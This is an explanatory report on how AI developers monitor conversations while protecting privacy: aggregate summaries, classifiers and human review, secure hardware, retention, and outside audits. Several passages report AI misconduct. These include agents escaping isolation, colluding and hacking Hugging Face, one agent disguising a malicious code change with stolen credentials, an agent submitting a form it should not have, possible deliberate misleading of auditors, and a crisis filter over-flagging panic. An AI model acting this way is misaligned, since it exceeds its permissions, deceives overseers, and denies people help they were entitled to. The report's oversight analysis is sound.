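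Descriptions also became vaguer. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the Clio-style title was "Russian Language Support and Communication". Urania's was "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", probably because "Russian" was not on the keyword list. A language model chose Urania's summaries over the Clio-style ones in 62 to 70 percent of comparisons. But when it scored them separately, both kinds averaged below 1.4 out of 5, so the comparisons are weak evidence that Urania's summaries are better.

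The guarantee covers each conversation separately, not everything a user has written, so someone who discusses an illness in several conversations gets much weaker protection. Liu and colleagues leave user-level protection to future work.

Researchers also ran a small leakage test on Urania and a Clio-style program. In half of 200 runs, they placed one sensitive conversation among 99 others, then checked whether any summary resembled it. The AUC, for which guessing gives 0.5, was 0.58 for the Clio-style program and 0.53 for Urania. The two look almost equally safe by this measure, but the test covered only an attacker who reads the summaries, not one who also plants conversations in the data.

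Annamalai and colleagues tried their attack on a simplified Urania. They left out the minimum group size and put every possible disease on the keyword list, which made the attack easier. The table shows how often the attacker was right when they named a disease:

| System | Qwen | Gemma | Llama | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clio | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Urania, epsilon 50 | 100% | 71% | 58% | 65% |
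| Urania, epsilon 25 | 51% | 15% | 35% | 48% |

Neither setting offers meaningful formal protection. Noise still helped because it sometimes put a random disease into a description, so the attacker could no longer trust what they read. The result with Qwen at an epsilon of 50 shows that a system can be formally differentially private and still fail completely. The researchers did not test the attack at the lower settings that a careful developer would choose, where the guarantee itself limits what any attacker can learn.

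### Private counts inside secure hardware

Clio and Urania protect people's privacy from readers of the final report, but the developer still holds the conversations. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin et al., 2025) describes a Google system that also hides the conversations from the developer. It uses confidential computing, which processes data inside hardware that hides it from the machine's operator and can prove which program is running. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* describes the system's use for Recorder, Google's app for recording and transcribing speech.

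The user's device encrypts the data and attaches a list of the programs allowed to process it. A service inside secure hardware gives the decryption key only to those programs. A language model reads each upload separately and answers a question about it, such as what kind of recording it is. Another program counts the answers and adds noise, and only the noisy counts leave the hardware. Outsiders can inspect the code and check a public log to see which programs the devices accept.

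The privacy guarantee holds even if an attacker plants uploads, because it doesn't depend on what the other records contain. The system doesn't yet prevent leaks through side channels, such as the length of an encrypted file or the time a program takes. In the version Cheu and colleagues describe, the guarantee covered each upload separately, so frequent users had less protection. Later slides on the USENIX site give an epsilon of 1 per user for discovering labels.

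For an overseer, aggregate summaries are a more private version of fixed labels. They could show that dangerous medical advice had become twice as common without letting the developer's employees open any conversations, but the employees would then have no examples to learn from.

### Why these reports miss a single grave incident

A report that hides whether any given conversation is in the data must also hide an incident that occurs in only one conversation. Suppose a model recommends a lethal dose once, and the overseer wants the report to raise an alarm. Differential privacy requires that

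chance of an alarm with the incident ≤ e^ε × chance of an alarm without it

leaving aside the tiny delta. If epsilon is 1 and the report raises false alarms 1 percent of the time, it can detect the incident at most 2.7 percent of the time. A better model or a cleverer algorithm can't improve on this, because the limit follows from the definition of privacy. The overseer could accept more false alarms, but the report would still be almost as likely to raise an alarm when nothing had happened.

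Repeated faults are much easier to detect, because the limit grows with every conversation that shows the fault:

| Conversations showing the fault | Highest possible detection rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 3 | 20.1% |
| 4 | 54.6% |
| 5 | 99.3% |

These are upper limits, and Urania's results suggest that real systems need far more cases. Private reports are therefore suited to tracking common faults and finding coordinated misuse, but not to detecting the first sign of a disaster.

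Clio usually has the same weakness, although it has no such mathematical limit. K-means puts every conversation in some group, so the lethal recommendation would probably join hundreds of harmless questions about medicines. The summarizing model reads only a sample of the group and describes what most members have in common. If the incident instead formed a small group with a few similar incidents, Clio would drop the group. Raising the minimum size, as Anthropic plans to do, makes planting harder but also hides larger clusters of failures. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding rare behavior, even behavior that could have very serious consequences, and that it can't prove something never happened.

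A developer could give up the formal guarantee and publish exact counts of specific faults. "One conversation contained a recommendation of a lethal dose" would alert an overseer without identifying the user to most readers. Under Anthropic's threat model, small counts that readers can work out by elimination are similarly harmful only if they lead to one of four listed harms. The remaining risk is that someone who already knows a lot about the user, or who has planted enough of the other conversations, could work out whose case it was.

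An exact count of that fault requires a classifier that checks every conversation, and even then the count wouldn't show what went wrong. The model may have misread the dose, or the user may have mentioned another medicine 20 messages earlier. Someone would have to read the conversation to find out.

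## Monitoring individual conversations

Sometimes a developer has to act on a single conversation. A user may be in immediate danger, someone may be using the model to commit a serious crime, or an agent may have done something that nobody asked it to do. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) gives an example of the last kind, in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. An aggregate summary is little help in these cases, because the developer has to know which conversation it was and what happened in it.

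### From classifier to human reader

Nobody can read every conversation, so a classifier first scores each one. Conversations that score above a threshold go to a small group of people authorized to open them. The developer keeps flagged conversations for a limited time, up to two years in Anthropic's case. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes this combination of automated detection and human review.

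*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a way to do the first step. After each of its replies, Claude receives a short instruction to assess the conversation. It indicates whether the request might be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, whether it refused, and how urgently a person should review the conversation, and it adds a one-sentence explanation. This takes little computation because the model has already processed the conversation.

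Claude Fable 5 flagged 78 percent of the potentially harmful conversations and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, with the threshold set so that 1 percent of harmless conversations triggered an alarm. The researchers measured this against a stronger classifier, so a harmful conversation that both systems missed would not lower the score. A model that assesses its own conversations may also repeat the mistakes it made in them. If a user has convinced Claude that he is a pharmacist, Claude may still believe him when it assesses the conversation.

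Detecting known illegal images takes much less judgment than detecting requests for help with a poison, because software can compare an upload's digital fingerprint with a list but can't identify such requests this way. Anthropic (2026) states on its Transparency Hub that it sent 15,079 child-safety reports to the US clearinghouse for such cases in the first half of 2026, and that 12,614 of them came from fingerprint matches.

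In the same six months, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts for all kinds of violations, including use from unsupported regions. Users filed 398,000 appeals and won 42,000, or about 11 percent. That figure isn't the share of all bans that were wrong, because some users with a good case never appeal, while those with a weak case have less reason to.

### How many innocent conversations reviewers read

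Suppose a developer checks one million conversations with a classifier that catches 78 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. How many innocent people have their conversations read depends almost entirely on the second figure. The share of harmful conversations is an assumption, so the table tries three values:

| Harmful conversations | Harmful and flagged | Innocent and flagged | Innocent share of all flags |
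|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7,800 | 9,900 | 56% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 780 | 9,990 | 93% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 78 | 9,999 | 99% |

In the middle case, reviewers would open almost 13 innocent conversations for every harmful one. Reading all the flagged conversations would take about 900 hours at five minutes each. The classifier is still very useful, since reviewers who read the same number at random would find about 11 harmful ones instead of 780.

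The innocent conversations that get flagged are also unlikely to be a random sample. A classifier for detecting overdoses is more likely to flag the man with Huntington's disease asking whether he can double his dose than someone asking for a recipe. False alarms therefore mostly affect people discussing things they would least want a stranger to read.

A developer can pass the flagged conversations to a slower and better classifier before anyone opens them, instead of raising the threshold, which would miss more real cases. If the second classifier filtered out 95 percent of the false alarms and kept 90 percent of the real cases, reviewers would open about 500 innocent conversations and 702 harmful ones. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because the second classifier is more likely to wrongly flag a conversation that the first one wrongly flagged.

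Reviewers must also read some conversations that the classifier did not flag. This means reading more innocent conversations, but without it the developer can't tell how many dangerous ones the classifier misses.

### Who sees what in three systems

Developers can divide this work in very different ways, as three systems in use show. Anthropic staff can link results from the version of Clio used for safety to accounts. OpenAI monitors the coding agents that its own employees use, and *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes the system. Grow Therapy, a US company, monitors an AI coach that talks to therapy clients between sessions. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) reports on 352,649 of the coach's conversations over ten months.

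| System | What software reads | Who sees results about one person | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clio, safety version | Conversations with Claude | A small number of authorized staff | Afterwards |
| OpenAI's agent monitor | Employees' agent sessions, including the model's reasoning | Two review teams, for suspicious sessions | After each session |
| Grow Therapy | Every client message | The client's therapist and designated quality reviewers | During the conversation and afterwards |

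According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, employees have no access to raw conversations when the company uses Clio for research. That assurance doesn't cover the safety version, so a user who reads only about the research version could easily misunderstand who may look at his account.

OpenAI's monitor raises fewer privacy problems because it covers the company's own staff at work. It uses GPT-5.4 Thinking to review an agent's actions and reasoning for conduct that conflicts with the employee's intent or company rules. Over five months it reviewed tens of millions of agent runs and produced about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, few enough for people to investigate. A false-alarm rate of 1 percent would have produced hundreds of thousands of alerts. But the monitor runs only after a session ends, so it can't stop an agent from deleting a database.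 Anthropic has similar coverage, since it extended its offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

Grow Therapy has to act faster. While one model writes the coach's reply, a second checks the client's message for signs of suicidal thoughts, self-harm, psychosis, violence at home or a medical emergency. If it detects a serious risk, the system pauses the conversation, displays a crisis line and notifies the client's therapist, who decides whether to restore access. For less serious concerns, the coach asks about the client's safety and suggests sources of help, and the system doesn't have to alert anyone.

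The therapist can view all of a client's coaching conversations, flagged or not. This is a lot of access, but the therapist already knows the client and has a professional duty to keep the client's secrets. A general chatbot has nobody in that position, so if it flagged the man with Huntington's, a stranger would read about his illness.

Another model scores every conversation for quality, and clinicians read a subset. They prioritize safety events, take more of the low-scoring and unusually long conversations, and include a random sample of unflagged ones. Clinicians confirmed poor quality about four times as often in conversations flagged as low quality as in unflagged ones. Scult and colleagues do not report the two underlying rates, which could be 80 and 20 percent or 4 and 1 percent. In the second case, 96 of every 100 flagged conversations would have been fine. They also publish no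 error rate for the model that watches for emergencies. Three of the five researchers work for Grow Therapy.

Human reviewers found faults that remained despite the automated scoring. The safety model was unnecessarily sending people who described panic symptoms to crisis resources, so the company adjusted the model's thresholds. Reviewers also noticed that the coach tended to side with clients against other people in their lives. This was partly because the coach's memory let it absorb a client's view over many turns, so the company gave it less of the earlier conversation. Scult and colleagues say later checks showed that both problems had improved.

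They argue against having a clinician approve every reply. People are bad at watching for rare events, and even motivated observers struggle to do so for more than half an hour. This is a good reason to send reviewers a short list of flagged conversations, although any that the classifier misses will probably stay unread.

### Hiding the text from whoever runs the system

Several technologies promise that a company can process conversations without seeing them. They protect against different people:

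| Method | Who cannot read the text | Who or what still can | What an overseer can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end encryption | The messaging company | The sender's and recipient's devices | Nothing about the content |
| On-device checking | The developer | The user's own device | Whatever the device reports |
| Confidential computing | The operator of the server | The approved program | Whatever the program releases |

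With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the intended recipient hold the keys needed to read a message. Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues (2025) stress in *How To Think About End-to-End Encryption and AI* that the guarantee also prevents the company carrying the message from learning anything about its content, even whether it contains a particular word. A safety score sent from a phone to the company, however short, would therefore break that guarantee.

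The method was designed for two people writing to each other. In a conversation with a chatbot, the recipient is a model on the developer's servers, which needs readable text to answer. Encrypting messages in transit prevents eavesdroppers on the network from reading them, but not the developer.

Knodel and colleagues recommend processing encrypted messages on the user's own device where possible. A small model on the phone could detect that the man was about to take a dangerous dose and warn him, and nobody else would need to know. This works badly against misuse, because a criminal controls his own phone and can remove the model or study it until he finds wording that it misses. The model also has access to only one user's messages, so it can't detect an operation spread over hundreds of accounts.

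Confidential computing moves the work to a server whose operator cannot read the text. Apple's Private Cloud Compute does this for requests too demanding for an iPhone. The phone encrypts the request so that only servers running software listed in a public log can open it, and those servers are designed to keep nothing after they reply. Google's Private AI Compute does something similar with Google's own AI chips. Because both are built to prevent company staff from reading requests, an overseer inside the company has almost nothing to investigate. Google's private analytics system, which counts kinds of recordings in its Recorder app, gives an overseer noisy totals but no individual cases.

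A developer could put a misuse classifier inside the protected hardware and release a conversation only if its score passed the threshold. Outsiders could check the published program to confirm that nothing else leaves the hardware. They would need to check the classifier's weights as well as the code, since a new classifier could release different conversations under the same rules. Human readers would still see the 1 percent of innocent conversations that the classifier wrongly flagged.

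The hardware's protections can be broken. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to record the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. On Intel servers, they recovered keys that the machine uses to prove which program is running, which would let an attacker fake that proof. On AMD servers, they recovered secret signing keys from software running inside the protected part of the machine. The attack requires physical access to the server, and chip makers generally exclude such attacks from their threat models. But the company that owns the data center has that access, and it is often the party the user wanted to keep out. The researchers did not demonstrate the attack on Apple's chips.

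None of these methods stops a model from memorizing its training data. Even perfectly secure hardware hides the text only during training. If a developer trains a model on the man's conversation inside such hardware and then deploys the model, the weights may contain his words, and a stranger may be able to extract them through the model's replies. This risk is partly why Knodel and colleagues hold that training shared models on encrypted messages is incompatible with end-to-end encryption, wherever the training takes place. They also say that a service should use a person's messages only to fulfill that person's requests, which would rule out using them to oversee the model.

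### What zero retention costs

Some business customers have contracts under which the developer doesn't store prompts or replies. The developer then can't leak them or hand them to a court, but it also can't compare today's messages with last week's or reread old ones if it later learns of a problem.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) gives stolen credentials as one reason to monitor usage. A thief using a hospital's account looks like the hospital, and only a pattern of unusual traffic reveals the difference. Anthropic had already begun keeping prompts to its most capable models for 30 days, even for customers with zero-retention contracts. In September 2026 it offered a compromise in which the records stay in cloud storage that the customer controls. Until the new system was ready, eligible customers could have zero retention on two of those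 models, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

The system entered public beta in November. It is meant to detect misuse spread across many requests, according to Kovacs (*Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, 2026). Abdullahi (*Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, 2026) reports that customers investigate the alerts themselves. This suits a hospital whose password has been stolen, because the hospital wants to catch the thief and is already allowed to see its own records. It is a much weaker check on a company whose managers are behind the misuse, since they would be investigating themselves.

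Investigators can use stored records to answer questions that nobody had thought of when the conversations took place. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and identified four cybersecurity evaluations, all built by the same partner company, in which its models had reached the open internet.

Keeping records doesn't mean that anyone will look at them in time. A letter from the office of US Rep. Casar points out that the earliest incident happened in April 2026 and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, makes the same objection to Anthropic's claim that its monitoring would reveal a badly misbehaving model. If Anthropic had retained these transcripts for only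 30 days, the April records would have been deleted long before the review started.

These transcripts came from tests and involved no patients, so keeping them for years does little harm to privacy. A developer can reasonably keep records of its own evaluations and internal agents much longer than it keeps the public's conversations.

### Alerts that nobody recorded

Monitoring can also fail without anyone noticing. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed such a failure on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate the replies. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the classifiers that should block help with biological weapons were not protecting this traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

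A marker intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. According to the report, flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". An overseer who watched only the alerts would have seen none for eleven months, which would have looked like an absence of misuse. Many of the outside vendors that supplied the contractors had no screening that would stop a would-be attacker from being hired.

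Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it could check afterwards. It had Claude Sonnet 5 go through everything the contractors had written, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from exercises in which people were trying to break the safeguards. Staff read the 62 and a random 30 from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations whose purpose could have been harmless or harmful.

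The review is a good example of what retention makes possible with little loss of privacy, because people read only 92 transcripts from a collection of 133 million exchanges. Its weak point is the first step, because if Sonnet 5 overlooked a dangerous conversation, reading the ones it flagged could not reveal the mistake. Under a zero-retention contract, there would have been no review, and Anthropic could only have guessed what had happened.

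Anthropic concluded that the discovery makes it more likely that similar problems remain undetected. Its February risk report had not considered the contractor platforms, and the company has now raised that report's risk assessment from "very low" to "low". A developer could catch such gaps earlier by sending invented dangerous requests through every route into its models each week and checking that each request reaches a reviewer. An outside overseer should ask for the results of those tests, because a low number of alerts means little without them.

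### Leaks from the monitor itself

A developer that wants a better classifier can train it on conversations that reviewers have already judged. But these are also the developer's most sensitive conversations. They include discussions of suicidal thoughts, crimes and illnesses, as well as conversations wrongly flagged for these topics. The classifier may memorize some of this material, especially if the developer repeats the harmful examples many times during training, which is a common way to make up for their rarity.

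How much training data an attacker can extract depends on what the monitor outputs. If it returns only a score, an attacker will find it hard to extract anyone's words, just as the reward models that Pappu and colleagues tested passed little of their training data on to the chatbot. Membership inference is a more realistic threat, because just learning that a suicide classifier was trained on the man's conversation would reveal something very private.

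Monitors that explain their decisions carry more risk. If a developer trains one on real cases to write sentences such as "a user with Huntington's disease plans to double his dose", the model learns to produce text that contains the secret. The booking bot that memorized its summaries of customers' requests leaked in this way. The explanations are also new sensitive records, and deleting the original chat does not delete them.

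On-device checking makes the problem worse because it puts the classifier's weights on every user's phone, where an attacker can query the classifier without limit. A developer that intends to distribute a classifier this way should not train it on real flagged conversations.

A monitor may not need to train on real conversations to improve. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* describes how the company rewrote its document on which biology requests to allow, asked experts to comment, and developed new training data from the document. The retrained classifier interrupts far fewer harmless requests and, according to Anthropic, still generally responds to harmful ones. Grow Therapy corrected its panic alarms by changing a threshold, a single number that can contain almost no information about any one client. In both cases, people could use real conversations to find the monitor's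 mistakes without training it on them.

If a developer does train on flagged conversations, it should take the same precautions with the monitor as with the chatbot, by planting canaries in the training data, testing for leaks and restricting access to the weights. It also has to decide what happens to the monitor when the retention period for those conversations ends. If a flagged chat is deleted after two years but a classifier trained on it stays in service for five, the man's information could still leak from the classifier.

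## Access for outside researchers and auditors

Most of what the public knows about how developers monitor conversations comes from the developers. To check a developer's account, an outsider needs the conversations, transcripts or weights behind it, but the developer has good reasons to keep these confidential. In 2026 several companies tried to give outsiders useful evidence without handing over this material.

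### Anthropic's pilot with three research groups

In spring 2026, Anthropic let three groups study Claude usage through Clio: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic believes these were the first public, independent studies of an AI company's own usage data. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations. Stanford and Oxford studied chats on Claude.ai, while METR studied sessions with the coding agent Claude Code from before and after the release of a new model.

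The researchers wrote the questions that Claude answered about each conversation, such as whether the assistant ever pushed back on the user. Anthropic first ran the questions on WildChat, where the researchers could compare Claude's answers with the actual conversations. After a final revision and a legal and privacy review, Anthropic ran the questions on the real data. Anthropic staff read every group description before releasing it. The researchers received only descriptions and counts, and had about 60 days to analyze them and share a first write-up.

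The Stanford group found that people gave Claude consequential tasks (work that affects others or is hard to undo) in over half of the conversations. The Oxford group found that users tended to push back when Claude refused or disagreed. METR's early results suggest that newer models save programmers more time. None of these studies was designed to test Anthropic's safety claims, so the pilot mainly gives auditors evidence about the method.

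The method was slow by the standards of an AI company and took a lot of staff time, so it would be hard to expand. The results also depended on how the researchers worded their questions. Anthropic's own staff revise their questions over several weeks, but the outside groups could not, because every new set of results would have needed another privacy review. Testing on WildChat was a poor substitute because its users tend to have casual and creative chats, and some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's data, although WildChat can be used to predict some rates of misconduct fairly well.

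These errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations, but METR found a partial check. It compared Claude's estimates of how long tasks take with known times from an earlier study of developers, and the two correlated. Other researchers could write a few hundred conversations with known answers, have Anthropic mix them into the sample, and count how many Claude labels correctly. If the invented conversations resembled real ones, this would give an error rate without exposing any user.

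### How independent the pilot was

Anthropic chose the partners from groups it already knew and trusted, paid for the analysis, ran every query and had the final say on which data to share. The contracts limited its right of review to user privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and accuracy. The researchers could publish findings that embarrassed the company. Anthropic asked them to correct how they had described its tool, but did not ask them to change their conclusions.

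Anthropic altered or removed 1.9 percent of the groups of conversations in Stanford's results, 3.3 percent in Oxford's and 1.8 percent in METR's. The Oxford figure excludes the question whose results Anthropic withheld entirely. Anthropic shared most descriptions of misuse but redacted those that explained how users had got around its safeguards. Publishing the redacted descriptions could have helped other attackers, but they are what a safety auditor would most want to see. An auditor could receive them under a confidentiality agreement.

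The redactions are a smaller problem than the researchers' inability to confirm that the sample was random or that the descriptions matched the conversations. Nothing suggests that Anthropic misled them, but the pilot would not have revealed it if Anthropic had. This limitation is acceptable for research on how people use Claude, but not for an audit of Anthropic.

Other arrangements leave the outsider to trust different things:

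| Arrangement | What the outsider can check | What the outsider must trust |
|---|---|---|
| The company runs the outsider's questions | Patterns in the summaries | The sample, Claude's answers and the summaries |
| The outsider reads raw records on site | What happened in each record | That the company supplied all the relevant records |
| The outsider's code runs on the company's data | The results of a calculation they designed | That the data is complete and the code ran unchanged |
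| Secure hardware certifies the calculation | Which program ran | The hardware, and the data that went in |
| Users donate their own chats | The text of those chats | That the donors resemble other users |

### METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let outsiders examine the raw records. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with each other, and that about 700 had joined the attack.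 The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

The team could also test whether OpenAI had given it enough transcripts. It picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts had written well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. OpenAI supplied both sets of records, but leaving something out of two matching sets is harder than leaving it out of one. An auditor of a chatbot could similarly compare the number of conversations in the monitoring logs with the number in the billing records. This comparison might have revealed much sooner that Anthropic's classifiers were not recording alerts from its contractors' chats.

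OpenAI gave the METR team more data when the team asked. The first visit lasted two days and covered about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. After METR pointed out gaps in its draft reports, OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied a much larger set.

The investigation still had serious limits. It covered seven agreed questions and excluded how the behavior had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The team couldn't query the unreleased model behind about 95 percent of the agents, and OpenAI said it had also closed that model to its own researchers. The transcripts were too long to read in full, so the team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze them, although Sol was the model behind most of the remaining agents. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's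 code under a harmless description, and Sol's analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR could not rule out that Sol had deliberately misled it.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. To address this, METR stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 in free computing credits. It admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some decisions during drafting. METR stands by its conclusions, but an auditor that depends on the company for its next invitation has a reason to soften its criticism.

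The transcripts came from agents in a test, so reading them exposed no user's secrets. If METR had the same access to ChatGPT conversations, its staff might read about the man with Huntington's disease. For most audits of chatbots, an outsider could read a small random sample of conversations on the company's premises, after software had removed names.

### Assessors working inside OpenAI

In November 2026, OpenAI announced longer visits by METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behavior such as deception.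 Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which will help readers judge its findings.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new safety program appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the program falls short of the promise, but welcomes the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI acted voluntarily.

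Such visits also depend on employees knowing what they may tell the visitors. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI says they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, carried by ABC News, 2026). The researchers accuse OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak, who was METR's technical contact during the investigation, says that OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job.

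Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR. The public evidence does not show which account is right. Either way, employees who brief an auditor need to know exactly what they may share, because they will say less if they could be fired for a mistake. A company could put these rules in writing and name someone outside the chain of command to settle doubtful cases. OpenAI's November protocols include sections on discussions with employees and on resolving disputes.

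### Running an auditor's code on private data

An auditor can also analyze records without seeing them. The company provides invented data in the same format as the records, the auditor uses it to write a program, and the company checks the program and runs it on the real records. The auditor receives only the result. PySyft, software from the nonprofit OpenMined, manages these steps. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes a 2023 pilot in which outside researchers used PySyft to study private viewing data from the video platform Dailymotion, and similar projects at Twitter and LinkedIn. NIST, the US standards agency, plans to use OpenMined's software for AI evaluations that involve sensitive data.

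EleutherAI describes an outside evaluator using PySyft to look for harmful material in a model's private training data. An auditor could use the same method to search training data for conversations from users who had opted out. The results would be much better evidence than a membership test. But the company could run the search on an incomplete copy of the data without the auditor knowing.

*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of real conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, separated the analysis from the text of the chats. Classifiers processed the text on secure servers, and the researchers analyzed files containing only the classifiers' outputs and other measurements. They published only figures that each combined data from more than 200 users. An outside auditor working this way would also need evidence that the classifiers were accurate.

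### Proof that a particular program ran

Confidential computing can give both sides evidence of what happened to their data. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a method that lets an evaluator test a company's model without seeing its weights, while the company never sees the test prompts:

1. One party starts a protected environment, called an enclave, on a server whose hardware encrypts everything in memory.
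2. The chip produces a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the software in the enclave and signs it with a secret key that originates in the chip itself.
3. Each party checks the signature and compares the hash with the one it expects. If the source code is public and always compiles to the same program, anyone can work out the expected hash.
4. The company sends in its weights and the evaluator sends in its prompts, both encrypted.
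5. Once both have approved the code, the enclave runs it, releases the result to whoever they agreed should have it, and shuts down.

The company may also want to hide part of the code that runs its model. In that case, a program checks that the hidden part uses only approved functions, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

The UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic tried an early version of a secure enclave for AI evaluation in 2024. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the trial used the public model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset in place of real secrets. The process took 28 minutes. The computer needed little more than one minute, and the people involved spent the rest agreeing on what to run.

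The 2026 pilot used real confidential data. The nonprofit AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on prompts from a safety benchmark owned by the industry group MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the same model on its own private prompts about harmful content in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the replies.

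This protection was weaker than the full method is designed to provide. Google could not replace all of its private functions with public ones, so outsiders could not inspect all the code, a limit AVERI accepted. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its hash, and Google's own services signed and verified the report on which software was running. The method depends on the server's owner and the chip's maker not conspiring against the user, but here Google owned both the server and the model under test. It also had the physical access needed for an attack like TEE.fail on the servers' Intel chips. The pilot therefore protects well against accidental leaks of test prompts into training data, but less well against deliberate attempts by Google to obtain them.

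The method also has to work for larger models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) said in January that the method would have to become significantly more efficient before it was practical for the most advanced systems. The August pilot ran on a machine with a single graphics processor, while the largest models need many connected ones.

With confidential conversations, enclaves may be most useful for testing a model on data that its developer should never see. A hospital could put its patients' real questions into an enclave, run a commercial model on them, and learn how often the model gave dangerous advice. The developer would receive no conversations to store or train on.

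The method is less useful for checking a developer's logs. The hardware can prove that an approved program counted the dangerous replies in a file, but not that the file contains every conversation. To test this, an auditor could send distinctive messages through ordinary accounts and check whether the program finds them.

### Access that does not depend on the company

Users can give researchers their own conversations. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people used their right of access under the GDPR to get their chat histories from OpenAI, then donated them. The researchers could read the text and follow each person over time without asking OpenAI to approve the study. Volunteers may differ from other users, though, and 300 people are too few to reveal most rare failures. Donors also can't consent for other people mentioned in their chats.

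Government institutes often depend on companies too. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the UK's institute has no regulatory power and receives no information about how the top models are trained.

Illinois will be the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). With a legal requirement, a developer can no longer avoid scrutiny by declining to invite auditors. But if the developer still selects the records, an auditor can confirm only that those records are in order. To check a claim about confidential conversations, the auditor needs to choose which ones to sample, even if only a program reads them.
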